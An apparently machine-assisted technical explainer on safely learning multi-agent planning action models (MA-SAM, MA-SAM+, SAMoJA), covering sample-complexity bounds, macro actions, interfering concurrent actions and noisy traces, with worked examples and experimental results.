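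The planner would still reject this joint action, because turning the lamp off contradicts the learned precondition light-on. More generally, any two actions that conflict in reality also conflict in the learned model, because every real effect is learned as either an effect or a precondition, and every real precondition is learned as a precondition. Most multi-agent planners return plans in which one agent acts at a time, so conflicts between simultaneous actions don't arise. These planners can use MA-SAM's model directly, even if the agents in the traces always acted together.

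### When more data removes an action

SAM's model can only become more permissive as SAM receives more traces, but MA-SAM can lose an action it had already learned. This happened in Mordoch and colleagues' experiments with a block-stacking domain, to which they had added a test fluent that agents could switch on and off. After 45 transitions, the learned model included the action stack, with the test fluent as a precondition. One of the next five transitions combined stack with the action that switches the fluent on, and the fluent went from false to true. MA-SAM deleted the precondition but could not determine which action had caused the change, so it removed stack from the model.

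The same could happen to open-door. Suppose the robot has always opened the door with the lamp lit, so the learned model permits the action only when the lamp is lit. Then, in a new trace, one robot opens the door in the dark while another presses the switch, and the lamp comes on. MA-SAM now excludes open-door everywhere, even in lit rooms, although the new trace gives no reason to doubt its earlier predictions.

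The learner could avoid this loss by keeping light-on as a precondition of open-door until it knows whether open-door lights the lamp. The precondition limits the action to states where the lamp is already lit, so the answer makes no difference there, even though the action doesn't really require light. In 2022, Mordoch and colleagues suggested a similar approach, replacing an ambiguous action with restricted versions whose effects are certain. MA-SAM removes the action instead, so unlike SAM it does not always return the strongest safe model. With the precondition kept, a robot could still open the door in the light. Before it could open the door in the dark, the learner would need a trace that separates the effect of open-door from that of the switch.

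## How many traces do several agents require, and what if two actions are never seen apart?

Traces that separate the effects of two actions may be rare or may not exist at all. Mordoch and colleagues prove that this can make the number of traces grow exponentially with the number of agents, whichever safe learner is used. They consider k agents with N_A actions each, a domain with N_F fluents, and traces in which at most κ agents act in the same step. For some domains of this size, every safe learner needs at least

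Ω((1/ε)(N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) + log 1/δ))

traces for approximate completeness, where Ω means "at least proportional to". C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ of the k agents, so N_A^κ · C(k, κ) is the number of joint actions in which exactly κ agents act. (The theorem assumes that N_F is at least 2 · N_A · k, and that ε and δ are below 1/4.)

### Why an unseen combination cannot be trusted

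Suppose three robots have one action each. The first opens a door, the second presses a switch and the third starts a fan. In reality, each action also lights a lamp. Two robots act at once in every trace, but the only pairs recorded with the lamp initially off are the door with the fan and the switch with the fan. The lamp came on both times.

In a new problem, the lamp starts off, and the goal is to have the door open, the switch pressed and the lamp lit, with the fan still off. Opening the door and pressing the switch would work, but the traces are also consistent with a world in which only starting the fan lights the lamp. In that world the lamp would stay off, so a safe learner has to reject the plan, whether the robots act together or one after the other.

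The proof uses a larger version of this example. Each action leaves its own mark, like the open door, and switches on a set of shared fluents called flags, like the lamp. Every problem starts with no marks and with exactly one flag off, chosen at random. With probability 1 − 4ε, the goal is empty and the agents do nothing. Otherwise, the goal requires the marks of κ random actions by different agents, no other marks, and all flags on.

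The only solution is to perform exactly those κ actions, and the trace records the agents doing so in one step. If no trace shows the agents performing exactly this combination while the flag is off, then whenever the flag came on, some other action was also taking place and could have been the sole cause.

With 4 agents, 5 actions each and 40 fluents, there are 20 marks and 20 flags. If agents act in pairs (κ = 2), there are 150 possible pairs of actions, which gives 3,000 equally likely combinations of a pair and a flag. At ε = 0.1, 40% of problems have a non-empty goal, and the learner must solve three quarters of those to keep its overall failure rate at 10%. It can solve only the combinations it has seen, so it must see 2,250 different ones. This takes about 10,400 traces on average because many combinations repeat, compared with 5,625 if none did.

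The constant in the proof, 1/(32ε), is less demanding. It gives these minimum numbers of traces, to which the δ term adds about one when δ is 0.05:

| Agents acting at once (κ) | Joint actions of that size | Minimum number of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 1,875 |
| 3 | 500 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 625 | about 7,800 |

(The paper misapplies Markov's inequality when deriving this constant, but counting the distinct combinations, as above, leads to the same constant.)

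The growth is exponential only if κ increases with the size of the team. Going from 4 to 8 agents, and so from 40 to 80 fluents, raises the minimum from 1,875 to 17,500 if the agents act in pairs, and from about 7,800 to 9.8 million if they all act at once. When only one agent acts at a time, the number of joint actions is proportional to the number of agents, which fits Mordoch and colleagues' earlier result for teams whose members take turns.

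These figures describe a worst case. In this construction, every action switches on every flag, so a flag never stays off and the learner can never rule out an action as a cause. The agents also never act alone unless κ is 1. The example with pairs has only 400 facts to learn about the flags, one for each combination of action and flag, and an operator could settle them all in 400 transitions by recording each action on its own with each flag off. As Mordoch and colleagues note, learning may be easier when the traces come from a more favourable distribution.

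A similar problem arises with a single agent if an action's effects depend on the situation. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. They prove that learning a useful safe model of such actions may take exponentially many samples. With 20 fluents, an effect could depend on any of 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) conditions. If each condition contains at most two literals, only 801 are possible, and learning becomes feasible.

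Limiting κ helps for much the same reason. The limit on conditions is an assumption about the domain, which a person has to supply and could get wrong. But κ is a property of the traces, so an operator can lower it by having fewer agents act at once while recording.

### What the bound says about SAM

For a single agent, the lower bound becomes Ω((1/ε)(N_F · N_A + log 1/δ)). Juba and colleagues proved an upper bound for SAM that grows at the same rate, so the number of traces SAM needs in the worst case is within a constant factor of the fewest any safe learner could need.

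SAM's upper bound and the lower bound differ by a large constant factor. With 5 actions, 20 fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 2,230 traces and the lower bound is 32. Much of this gap comes from loose steps in the lower bound's proof. At this size, the proof's construction has 15 flags and therefore 75 action-flag pairs. A learner would need about 260 traces on average to see enough of these pairs, and SAM's upper bound is less than nine times that number.

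### Two actions that always occur together

Every safe learner needs at least as many traces as the lower bound, but MA-SAM can need far more. Suppose that in every trace one robot opens the door in the dark while another presses the switch, and the lamp comes on. MA-SAM then leaves both actions out of its model, however many such traces it is given. Mordoch and colleagues conclude that the number of traces MA-SAM needs can be unbounded.

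A planner could safely have the robots take the two actions together, as they did in every trace. If they take both, it doesn't matter which one affects the lamp. The traces therefore contain enough information for a safe plan, but MA-SAM cannot use it because its model describes each action separately.

One remedy, which Mordoch and colleagues call SAM over Joint Actions (SAMoJA), is to treat every joint action as a single action. It learns that opening the door and pressing the switch together lights the lamp, without determining which action is responsible.

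SAMoJA runs SAM on joint actions, so SAM's bound applies with the number of joint actions in place of the number of actions. For the team of four with 40 fluents, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 17,600 traces if one agent acts at a time, 149,000 if up to two do, and 1.14 million if all four may act at once. These numbers are 70 to 150 times the lower bounds but grow similarly, so in the worst case a safe learner cannot do much better than learn each joint action separately.

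In less extreme cases, SAMoJA leaves much of the information in the traces unused, because it excludes every joint action that no trace contains. It would exclude a robot pressing the switch alone, even if MA-SAM could infer the switch's effects from other transitions.

The model can also be too large to plan with, at 1,295 joint actions for the team of four. Multi-agent planners cannot use SAMoJA's output because it describes the whole team as a single agent. Mordoch and colleagues did not implement SAMoJA for their experiments because its models are large and it cannot generalise.

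### How MA-SAM+ combines the two approaches

MA-SAM+ learns separate models of single actions where the traces allow it, and uses macro actions to model joint execution only where doubt remains. A macro action here is a set of actions that different agents perform in the same step, whereas in single-agent planning it is usually a sequence of actions.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run MA-SAM and keep the admitted actions, the learned preconditions of all actions, and the clauses about effects.
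2. For each clause that names an action MA-SAM did not admit, take the set of actions in the clause. Then add every union of these sets.
3. Create a macro action for each set, and work out which parameters its member actions have to share.
4. Give the macro action all the learned preconditions of its members.
5. Go through every clause that names at least one member. If the macro action contains all the actions in the clause, with matching parameters, add the clause's literal to its effects. Otherwise, add the literal to its preconditions.

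For the two robots that always act together, one clause about the lamp is unresolved: IsEff(light-on, open-door) ∨ IsEff(light-on, press-switch). MA-SAM+ combines open-door and press-switch into a macro action. Because the macro action contains both actions in the clause, light-on is one of its effects. The planner can therefore have the robots light the lamp together, although neither may act alone. After the planner finds a plan, the macro action is split into its two parts, one for each robot.

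### Matching the parameters

When actions have parameters, a macro action must also specify which of its members' parameters refer to the same object. Suppose one robot opens a kitchen door while another presses a switch in the kitchen, and the kitchen lights up. Write the actions as open-door(d, r) and press-switch(w, q), where d is a door, w is a switch, and r and q are rooms. The clause is then

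IsEff(lit(r), open-door) ∨ IsEff(lit(q), press-switch).

MA-SAM+ builds a graph with a node for each parameter of each action in the set. It connects two nodes if some clause matches them to the same parameter of a fluent. Here it connects r and q, because each could be the room that lights up. Each connected group of nodes becomes one parameter of the macro action, as does each unconnected node. The macro action therefore has three parameters: a door, a switch and one room.

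The combined action lights up the room where the robots use it, and they can use it in any room, not just the kitchen. But it does not let one robot open the kitchen door while the other presses a switch in the hall, because the kitchen would light up if opening the door turns on the light, and the hall would if the switch does.

Mordoch and colleagues' own example is more abstract. The actions a₁(x, y, z) and a₂(w, q) always occur together, and a fluent ℓ becomes true of two objects that both actions involve. The graph connects x with w and z with q but leaves y unconnected, so the macro action again has three parameters. Its effect is ℓ applied to the two shared parameters.

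The graph can also connect parameters that should stay separate. Suppose a robot moves from one room to another while a second robot presses a switch. In one trace the switch is in the room the first robot enters, and in another it is in the room that robot leaves. The switch's room lights up in both traces. If the moving robot's other room was already lit each time, both clauses stay unresolved. The graph then connects both of the moving robot's rooms to the switch's room, so all three become one parameter. The macro action would require the robot to move from a room to itself, which makes it useless. Two macro actions with different matchings would avoid this, but the algorithm creates only one for each set of actions.

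### When an unresolved literal becomes a precondition

A macro action may resolve one ambiguity but not another. The next example has three actions and four recorded transitions. The cause of the door opening is clear because the other two actions don't involve a door.

| Actions | Lamp before and after | Fan before and after |
|---|---|---|
| open-door, press-switch | dark → lit | on → on |
| open-door, start-fan | lit → lit | off → on |
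| press-switch | lit → lit | off → off |
| start-fan | dark → dark | on → on |

The last two transitions show that pressing the switch does not start the fan and that starting the fan does not light the lamp. Two clauses remain unresolved. Either open-door or press-switch lights the lamp, or both do, and likewise either open-door or start-fan starts the fan, or both do. MA-SAM admits none of the three actions. MA-SAM+ creates these macro actions, shown without their effects on the door:

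| Macro action | Added precondition | Effects on lamp and fan |
|---|---|---|
| open-door, press-switch | fan on | lamp on |
| open-door, start-fan | lamp on | fan on |
| open-door, press-switch, start-fan | none | lamp on, fan on |

Opening the door and pressing the switch together certainly lights the lamp, but it might also start the fan. MA-SAM+ therefore allows this macro action only when the fan is already running, so any effect on the fan makes no difference. The macro action with all three members needs no such restriction because it contains every possible cause of both changes.

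An example in the paper has the same structure, with abstract actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and also ends with three macro actions. But the pseudocode, taken literally, would create a fourth, consisting of open-door alone, because the clause that identifies open-door as the cause of the door opening contains an action that MA-SAM did not admit. This "macro action" would require the lamp to be lit and the fan to be running, and would be safe. It would also reduce what is lost when new data makes an action ambiguous, since a robot could still open the door where the ambiguity doesn't matter.

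The method resembles the extended version of SAM by Juba and colleagues, which handles a single action whose parameters may stand for the same object. When it is unclear which parameter of A(x, y) an effect belongs to, their algorithm creates restricted copies of the action, called proxy actions. One copy requires x and y to be the same object, so the effect is certain. Another requires the fact to be true of both objects already, so the effect changes nothing. The algorithm's running time can also be exponential, because it creates a copy for every subset of the unresolved clauses.

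### Why macro actions are safe

Every action in a permitted macro action is applicable in the real domain, because the macro action has all of its members' learned preconditions and these include the real ones. The macro action's predicted effects are also correct, because MA-SAM+ adds an effect only if the macro action contains every action in some clause, and at least one action in each clause really has that effect.

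The remaining danger is an effect that the model leaves out. Suppose a member of the macro action really lights the lamp, but the macro action does not list light-on as an effect. There are two possibilities:

- The lamp was lit before every recorded use of that member. Light-on is then still among its preconditions, and so among those of the macro action.
- The lamp was dark before one of those uses. It must have been lit afterwards, so MA-SAM added a clause that names this member. Since the macro action does not list the effect, it cannot contain all the actions in the clause with matching parameters, and MA-SAM+ has added light-on to its preconditions.

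Either way, the model permits the macro action only when the lamp is already lit, so the missing effect is harmless.

This argument requires keeping clauses that a standard logic simplifier would delete, so an implementation could easily get it wrong. If a robot opens the door alone in the dark and the lamp comes on, open-door certainly lights the lamp. The clause "open-door or press-switch" is then true whatever the switch does, so a simplifier would remove it. But press-switch may also light the lamp, and the clause is the only record of that possibility. Without it, MA-SAM+ could combine press-switch with a third action because of an unrelated ambiguity, and then predict that the lamp stays dark when it may come on. The paper's example keeps such clauses, although its description of the algorithm mentions only that MA-SAM minimises them by unit propagation.

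### The cost in running time

MA-SAM+ runs in O(|A|^k · k · N² · T) time, where k is the number of agents and, as in MA-SAM's bound, |A|, N and T are the numbers of actions, parameter-matched literals and transitions. For 5 actions, 4 agents, 40 literals and 1,000 transitions, this is about 4 billion steps, compared with 32 million for MA-SAM. With 10 agents and the other values unchanged, MA-SAM+ takes about 156 trillion steps.

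The exponential factor comes from the unions in the second step. If few clauses stay unresolved, MA-SAM+ has few sets to combine and runs much faster. If no clauses stay unresolved, it returns the same model as MA-SAM.

As printed, the pseudocode does not limit the size of the unions, so it can also exceed the stated bound. With 20 actions there are about a million possible sets, but only 6,195 have one to four members. A team of four agents cannot carry out a macro action with five members in one step, so an implementation should discard sets with more than four members. It should also discard any set that would require one agent to perform two actions at once.

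Macro actions also make planning harder by adding to the actions available at each step, but they let MA-SAM+ use any planner that accepts ordinary actions. For their extended SAM, Juba and colleagues instead suggested passing the unresolved clauses to a conformant planner, as EPI-SAM later did for masked traces. In principle this would also work for several agents. One robot could then open the door and another press the switch two steps later, with a guarantee that the lamp ends up lit. A macro action requires both robots to act in the same step.

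### Does MA-SAM+ need only finitely many traces?

Mordoch and colleagues prove that MA-SAM+ is safe and bound its running time, but they give no upper bound on the number of traces it needs. In their conclusion, they describe only SAMoJA's sample complexity as bounded. The exponential lower bound applies to MA-SAM+ too, because it holds for every safe learner.

MA-SAM+ solves the problem that motivated it, because when two actions always occur together, it needs only one trace to allow them to be repeated under the same conditions. But if the rule for preconditions is followed as printed, no number of traces is enough in some other cases. The following example is not in the paper.

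Suppose the traces for the three robots from the start of this section, each of which lights the lamp, now include all three pairs acting in the dark. Each pair gives one clause about the lamp. The macro action for the door and the switch contains both actions in the first clause, so light-on becomes one of its effects. But it contains only the door action from the clause for the door and the fan, so light-on also becomes one of its preconditions. Under the model, the robots therefore cannot open the door and press the switch together in the dark, although a trace shows them doing so.

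The macro action with all three members does not have this precondition, but it also starts the fan. If the goal requires the fan to stay off, the planner finds no plan, and more traces of the same three pairs will not help. The planner could have solved this problem when the traces contained only the door with the switch, and SAMoJA can still solve it.

A footnote in the paper mentions that a literal can end up as both a precondition and an effect of the same macro action, but the paper does not discuss the consequences. MA-SAM+ could safely omit the precondition whenever the literal is a guaranteed effect. If one clause already guarantees that the macro action lights the lamp, it doesn't matter whether another member lights it too.

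This change fixes the example but does not by itself establish a finite bound on the number of traces for every domain. A user who needs such a bound can add SAMoJA's joint actions to the model that MA-SAM+ returns. The combined model is safe because both parts are. It can also solve every problem that SAMoJA's model can, so SAMoJA's bound applies to it. The user adds only the joint actions that appear in the traces, since SAMoJA permits no others. With 1,000 recorded transitions, that means at most 1,000 extra actions, even for a team of ten with 60 million possible joint actions.

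## How do the multi-agent learners perform, and what if agents interfere with each other?

The safety proofs for MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ assume that simultaneous actions do not interfere with each other. Mordoch and colleagues tested both algorithms in eight domains where this is true. Seven are from the Competition of Distributed and Multi-Agent Planners (CoDMAP), a standard benchmark of twelve domains with 20 problems each. The eighth is based on the video game Overcooked and has two cooks who chop vegetables and deliver meals. The baseline was SAM, which discarded every transition in which more than one agent acted.

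### Making agents act at the same time

The multi-agent planners that solved the training problems return plans in which the agents take turns, so the experimenters merged compatible actions into joint actions. Even then, only one agent acted in most transitions, from 76% of them in a delivery domain called Logistics to 98% in Satellite.

To get more simultaneous actions, the experimenters added a dummy fluent and two dummy actions, one to switch it on and one to switch it off. They inserted a dummy action into each step with probability 0.65, which cut the share of solo transitions to between 10% and 34%. Excluding dummy actions, no step contained more than two actions, even in problems with 12 agents.

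Some randomly chosen problems also had the dummy fluent added to their goals. SAM cannot solve these problems because a dummy action always occurs alongside another action, and SAM discards all such transitions. Its low scores therefore reflect the design of the test as well as the data it discards.

In each domain, 80% of the problems supplied training traces and the rest served as tests. The experimenters repeated this five times with different splits. The learners received up to 100 transitions, except in Rovers (1,000) and Overcooked (800), where they needed more. The planner Fast Downward had 15 minutes to solve each test problem, and a separate program checked its plans against the real action model.

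### What the learners achieved

The next table shows the results for MA-SAM and SAM at the largest number of transitions reported for each domain. Applicability is the share of an action's uses in the test traces that the learned model permits, averaged over all actions. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are real, so a safe model can have low precision here, unlike in the PI-SAM experiments.

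| Domain | Most agents | Transitions | Applicability, MA-SAM | Applicability, SAM | Precision, MA-SAM | Precision, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 4 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Depots | 12 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Driverlog | 8 | 80 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Logistics | 7 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Satellite | 10 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
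| Sokoban | 4 | 95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rovers | 10 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Overcooked | 2 | 800 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

MA-SAM's precision is low because it keeps many superfluous preconditions, but most of them do little harm. In Blocks, for example, an agent can pick up a block only if it is not already holding that block. The real model does not list this precondition because it follows from the other preconditions. In Logistics, a third of the learned preconditions were superfluous, yet the model permitted 99% of the recorded uses.

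MA-SAM also found between 90% and 100% of the real effects by the end of training, but this measure is not very informative. SAM scored 100% in Blocks after five transitions, when its model did not yet permit any recorded action. Evidently, an action that the learner has not learned still counts as 100%.

MA-SAM outperforms SAM in Blocks because it has more data, not because it learns more per transition. SAM reached an applicability of 0.38 using only the solo transitions, about 7 of the 70, while MA-SAM needed 25 transitions to reach 0.41. In Overcooked, MA-SAM did learn more per transition, reaching 0.86 with 200 transitions of all kinds, while SAM reached 0.65 with roughly 250 solo transitions.

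### Where macro actions help

MA-SAM+ had its clearest advantage in Depots. After ten transitions, the planner solved 73% of the test problems with the MA-SAM+ model and none with the MA-SAM model, although MA-SAM's applicability was already 0.53. A problem usually needs several different actions, so one missing action can make it unsolvable.

The dummy fluent probably explains much of this gap. Depots has five actions, so each appears about twice in ten transitions. If the dummy actions switch the fluent on and off equally often, there is about a 50% chance that both uses of an action end with the fluent in the same state. MA-SAM may then be unable to determine whether the action affects the fluent, in which case it removes the action. MA-SAM+ can still include it in a macro action with the dummy action. After ten uses, the chance that all of them ended with the fluent in the same state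 is only about 0.2%, so macro actions should matter most when data is scarce.

New data can also make an action ambiguous later in learning. In Blocks and Logistics, this reduced the share of problems solved with MA-SAM's model to zero at 50 and 55 transitions. Applicability fell much less, from 0.68 to 0.65 in Blocks and from 0.93 to 0.86 in Logistics. Macro actions reduced such losses, but they also give the planner more actions to consider. In Satellite, the share solved with MA-SAM+ dropped by 45% between 20 and 30 transitions, possibly because the planner ran out of time.

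Mordoch and colleagues report that MA-SAM+ did better than MA-SAM in every domain, though in their abstract they call the two comparable in many settings. Both beat SAM, which solved no test problems in Blocks, Satellite or Sokoban.

MA-SAM and MA-SAM+ tied in a separate experiment on Rovers, which had no dummy actions. The experiment used 2, 4, 8 or 16 rovers, and only one agent acted in 79% to 94% of the transitions. Both algorithms outperformed SAM mainly with four rovers. With two, there were too few joint actions for the choice of algorithm to matter much. With eight, all three did poorly, and with 16, none solved any problems. If agents rarely act at the same time, a user may therefore lose little by discarding the joint transitions.

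### Far fewer traces than the worst case

In the worst case, safe learning requires many more traces than these experiments used. For a worst-case domain with 12 agents, five actions each and two agents acting at once, every safe learner needs at least about 62,000 traces at ε = 0.1. In Depots, which has up to 12 agents and five actions, the model MA-SAM learned from 30 transitions permitted 87% of the recorded action uses.

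The Depots results don't contradict the theorem, because Depots is much easier than the domain used in its proof. In Depots, agents share action definitions, an action can change only facts about the objects it involves, and many steps contain one real action plus a dummy action. The theorem also concerns the share of new problems solved, not applicability, and Depots had only about three test problems per split.

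Simultaneous actions seem to make learning harder. In 2022, Mordoch and colleagues used traces in which agents took turns, and SAM needed an average of 38 transitions in Blocks, 47 in Logistics and about 350 in Rovers to learn models good enough to solve every test problem. In the 2026 experiments, both new algorithms stayed below 40% in Rovers even with 1,000 transitions.

The two studies generated their Rovers problems differently, so simultaneous actions may not be the only cause. Rovers is also a difficult domain, with nine actions and 25 fluents. Almost every goal requires a rover to send data, and the three actions that send data have five or six parameters each. A fluent can match these parameters in many ways, and each match is a possible precondition that the traces have to rule out.

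### When two actions together do something new

Now suppose that actions do interfere, because a table is so heavy that two robots must lift both ends at once to raise it. Neither action raises the table alone, so MA-SAM's "must be an effect" rule is false. Two transitions are enough to mislead it:

| Joint action | Table before and after | What MA-SAM infers |
|---|---|---|
| lift-left, lift-right | down → raised | at least one of the actions raises the table |
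| lift-left, no-op | down → down | lift-left does not raise it, so lift-right does |

In the learned model, one robot can then raise the table by lifting the right end, and a plan that relies on this will fail.

In this example, the additional trace made the model unsafe. Given only the first transition, MA-SAM would have admitted neither action, and MA-SAM+ would have combined the two actions into a macro action that correctly raises the table.

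*Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, by Boutilier and Brafman (2001), describes a different problem, in which two agents put blocks on a table and carry it to another room. They have to lift both ends at once, because the blocks slide off if only one end goes up. If every trace shows them lifting together, the blocks always stay in place, so MA-SAM learns that lifting an end raises that end and does nothing to the blocks. The learned model therefore lets one agent lift its end alone and predicts that the blocks will stay on the table. Macro actions do not help, because nothing in the traces looks ambiguous.

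A correct macro action can still cause an accident if its parts are executed separately. In their experiments, Mordoch and colleagues replaced each macro action with its member actions in sequence before checking the plan. This makes no difference when the actions do not interfere, but if two robots lift the table one after the other, they will drop the blocks.

### When one action blocks another

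*Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, 2019) uses a maze in which only one agent can go through a door at a time. Suppose the traces show agents going through one by one. MA-SAM learns that an agent has to be on one side of the door and ends up on the other. Since each agent changes only its own position, the learned model allows two agents to go through together, which is impossible in the maze.

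A planner that lets only one agent act at a time would avoid this error but not the errors with the table, which arise when a robot acts alone.

Some violations show up in the traces. Boutilier and Brafman mention a communication line that cannot carry messages from both ends at once. Suppose that two simultaneous messages get lost in one trace, and a single message arrives in another. MA-SAM's clauses then contradict each other, because the first trace implies that sending never delivers a message and the second implies that it does. A user who checks for contradictions would notice that the assumption is false. The clauses in the door and table examples are consistent, so this check would miss those violations.

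### What a safe learner can do about interference

If any combination of actions may behave in its own way, the learner must fall back on SAMoJA, which permits only the joint actions in the traces. Mordoch and colleagues discuss several assumptions that would ease this restriction, but did not test them.

Suppose first that actions can block each other but never change each other's effects. MA-SAM can still learn the effects, and the learner only has to find out which actions can occur together. If every conflict involves at most two actions, the learner can permit any joint action whose pairs of actions have all appeared together in the traces. For ten agents with five actions each, there are 1,125 pairs to observe instead of about 60 million joint actions. The learner also has to record which objects the actions share, because seeing two robots go through different doors does not show that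 they could use the same door together.

A conflict can also depend on how many agents use an object. In the maze, a boat moves only if at least two agents row it. If the traces show two agents rowing it at one time and four at another, the learner can permit any number from two to four. This takes little data, but it assumes that the permitted numbers form an unbroken range, and it applies only to actions that share an object. In another domain used by Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson, one agent must press a switch while another turns a key, so the actions share no object.

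Other conflicts, such as two trucks loading the same package, are visible in the learned model. The learner can check for these conflicting pairs of actions and have the planner exclude them, which also leaves fewer combinations to search. This check would not detect the problem with the door.

Actions that produce new effects together are harder to learn, because the learner cannot infer their combined effects from data on the separate actions. The task is easier if someone has labelled the joint actions that have special effects. *Representing and Planning with Interacting Actions and Privacy* (Shekhar and Brafman, 2020) proposes a compact language for interacting actions, and a planner can translate problems written in it into ordinary single-agent problems. MA-SAM+ can already treat a labelled joint action as a macro action, with the agents among its parameters. Without labels, the learner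 needs a limit on how many actions can combine to produce a new effect, and must then learn the effects of every combination up to that size.

### Writing down effects that depend on other agents

Planning researchers have found compact ways to describe interference. Boutilier and Brafman add a list to each action that specifies which other actions must, or must not, occur in the same step. Going through the door would list the same action by any other agent as forbidden. Conditional effects can refer to other actions too. For a block on the table, lift-left has the effect

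{on-table, ¬lift-right} ▷ {¬on-table},

which means that if the block is on the table and nobody lifts the right end in the same step, the block falls off.

Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson express this by treating actions as additional fluents. For a joint action a, let L(a) be the set of literals stating which actions occur in that step and which do not. The effects of a in state s are then

eff(s, a) = the union of eff(s ∪ L(a), aⱼ) over all actions aⱼ in a.

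Each action's effects thus depend on the state and on what the other agents are doing. An ordinary planner plans with such a description by building each joint action in three phases. It selects an action for each agent that will act, applies all the selected actions, then resets the bookkeeping.

The translation needs only 4 + 3|A| actions, where |A| is the number of individual actions. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 154 actions. In a maze with six agents, planning took 54 seconds when every joint action was listed, for a total of 31,248 actions, and about a third of a second with the translation, which had 484. With 100 agents, the planner still found a solution in under five minutes. Planning was harder in other tests, where the best version of the method solved 52 of 84 problems within 30 minutes.

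This notation could also help a learner, because it expresses interference as conditional effects, which safe learners can already handle, though the number of possible conditions can be large. If an effect can depend on any combination of the other agents' actions, the learner has to consider about 10 million combinations (6⁹) for each action in the team of ten. If it can depend on the presence or absence of at most one other action, there are only 91 possibilities: 45 actions that may have to be present, 45 that may have to be absent, and no dependence at all. If two robots always lift the table together in the traces, such a learner would not let one robot lift its end alone until it had a trace showing what happens to the blocks.

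## Do guarantees remain when recorded values are wrong, or when two complications occur together?

All the safe learners described so far assume that every value they read is correct. PI-SAM can stay safe when most of its data is missing, but a single wrong value can make its model unsafe.

### One wrong value

Suppose a trace starts with the robot outside in the dark, holding the key. The robot opens the door, and the recorder gets one value wrong:

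| | has-key | door-open | inside | light-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real state before open-door | true | false | false | false |
| Recorded state before | false | false | false | false |
| Recorded state after | true | true | false | true |

SAM infers that open-door doesn't require the key. It also infers that opening the door gives the robot a key, because has-key appears to change from false to true. PI-SAM infers the same, since no value is missing. Once the traces also include a correctly recorded opening, the learned model allows a robot without a key to open the locked door, and the plan fails.

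More traces will not repair the model. Neither algorithm restores a precondition, and no correct trace contradicts the false effect, because the robot does hold the key after every opening. If the same error occurred just after take-key, a consistency check could detect it, since take-key would seem to provide a key in some traces and not in others. Here the error is in the first state of the trace, so there is no earlier action to compare it with.

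When recorded values are wrong, more data can make the model less safe. If each value has a 1% chance of being wrong, a real precondition has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of surviving 100 transitions, and a chance below 1% of surviving 500. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of learners that work by elimination, because they discard the true hypothesis after one noisy observation.

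Errors can also affect the actions in a log. *Learning Action Models from Disordered and Noisy Plan Traces* (2019) considers records that list actions in the wrong order. If a log swaps take-key and open-door, the robot again seems to open the door without the key. In domains with numbers, the learner's own arithmetic can also introduce errors, and *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) applies its definition of safety only when learning involves no numerical errors.

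### Could a learner be safe with high probability?

If errors are random, the goal could be a model that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. One approach is to read every value several times and mask it unless all the readings agree. This turns most wrong values into missing ones, which PI-SAM can handle.

If each reading is wrong independently with probability 1%, four readings of the same value are all wrong with probability 10⁻⁸. Suppose a value is kept only when its four readings agree. In 1,000 recorded states with 20 fluents each, the chance that any of the 20,000 values is kept with an error is then at most 0.02%, so PI-SAM's model is safe with probability at least 99.98%. About 96% of the values are kept, so both values of a pair are kept 92% of the time, and PI-SAM's bound on the number of traces rises by only about 8%.

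The calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, but a camera that misreads a shadow as a key will probably do so in all four readings.

If each value is read only once, the learner has to count how often the readings contradict a possible precondition. Suppose readings are wrong 5% of the time and the lamp appears dark in 14 of 100 recorded door openings. If opening the door required light, 14 or more such errors would occur with probability below 0.0005, so the learner could fairly safely delete light-on from the preconditions. It would need a similar test for effects.

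This method requires a good estimate of the noise rate. If the lamp is really dark in 1% of openings and readings are wrong 5% of the time, it will appear dark in 5.9% of them. Given enough traces, a learner that knows the noise rate exactly can tell 5.9% from 5%. A learner that knows only that the rate is at most 6% has to keep the precondition however many traces it receives, because noise alone could explain all the dark readings.

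These calculations suggest that a high-probability guarantee is possible under strong assumptions, but no one appears to have published a proof of one for a safe action model learner.

### Learners for noisy traces

*Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces* (Lamanna and Serafini, 2024) presents NOLAM, which treats both the action model and the true states as uncertain. It uses traces recorded by noisy sensors to compute the probability that each fact is a precondition or an effect of each action. It then outputs either the most probable model or one sampled from these probabilities. Lamanna and Serafini report that the learned models matched the real ones more closely, and worked better on new problems, than models learned by earlier methods.

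A safe learner has to account for every model that could plausibly be correct, while NOLAM's output may well be the best guess available. Suppose there is a 10% chance that open-door requires the key. The most probable model leaves out this precondition, and a plan that opens the door without the key has a 90% chance of working. If the probabilities were reversed, the most probable model would include the precondition. A safe learner would keep it in both cases.

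The version of NOLAM in AMLGym, a software library of action model learners, takes the noise rate as an input and sets it to zero by default. It also marks any relevant fact not listed in a recorded state as false. This is correct if the traces list every true fact, but with masked traces it would turn missing values into wrong ones.

Jewett and colleagues' learner, OHCAM, instead collects its own data. It multiplies a hypothesis's probability by a factor ε for each wrong prediction, so one bad reading makes the true hypothesis less likely without eliminating it. It also multiplies the probability by α for each condition in the hypothesis, which favours simpler hypotheses.

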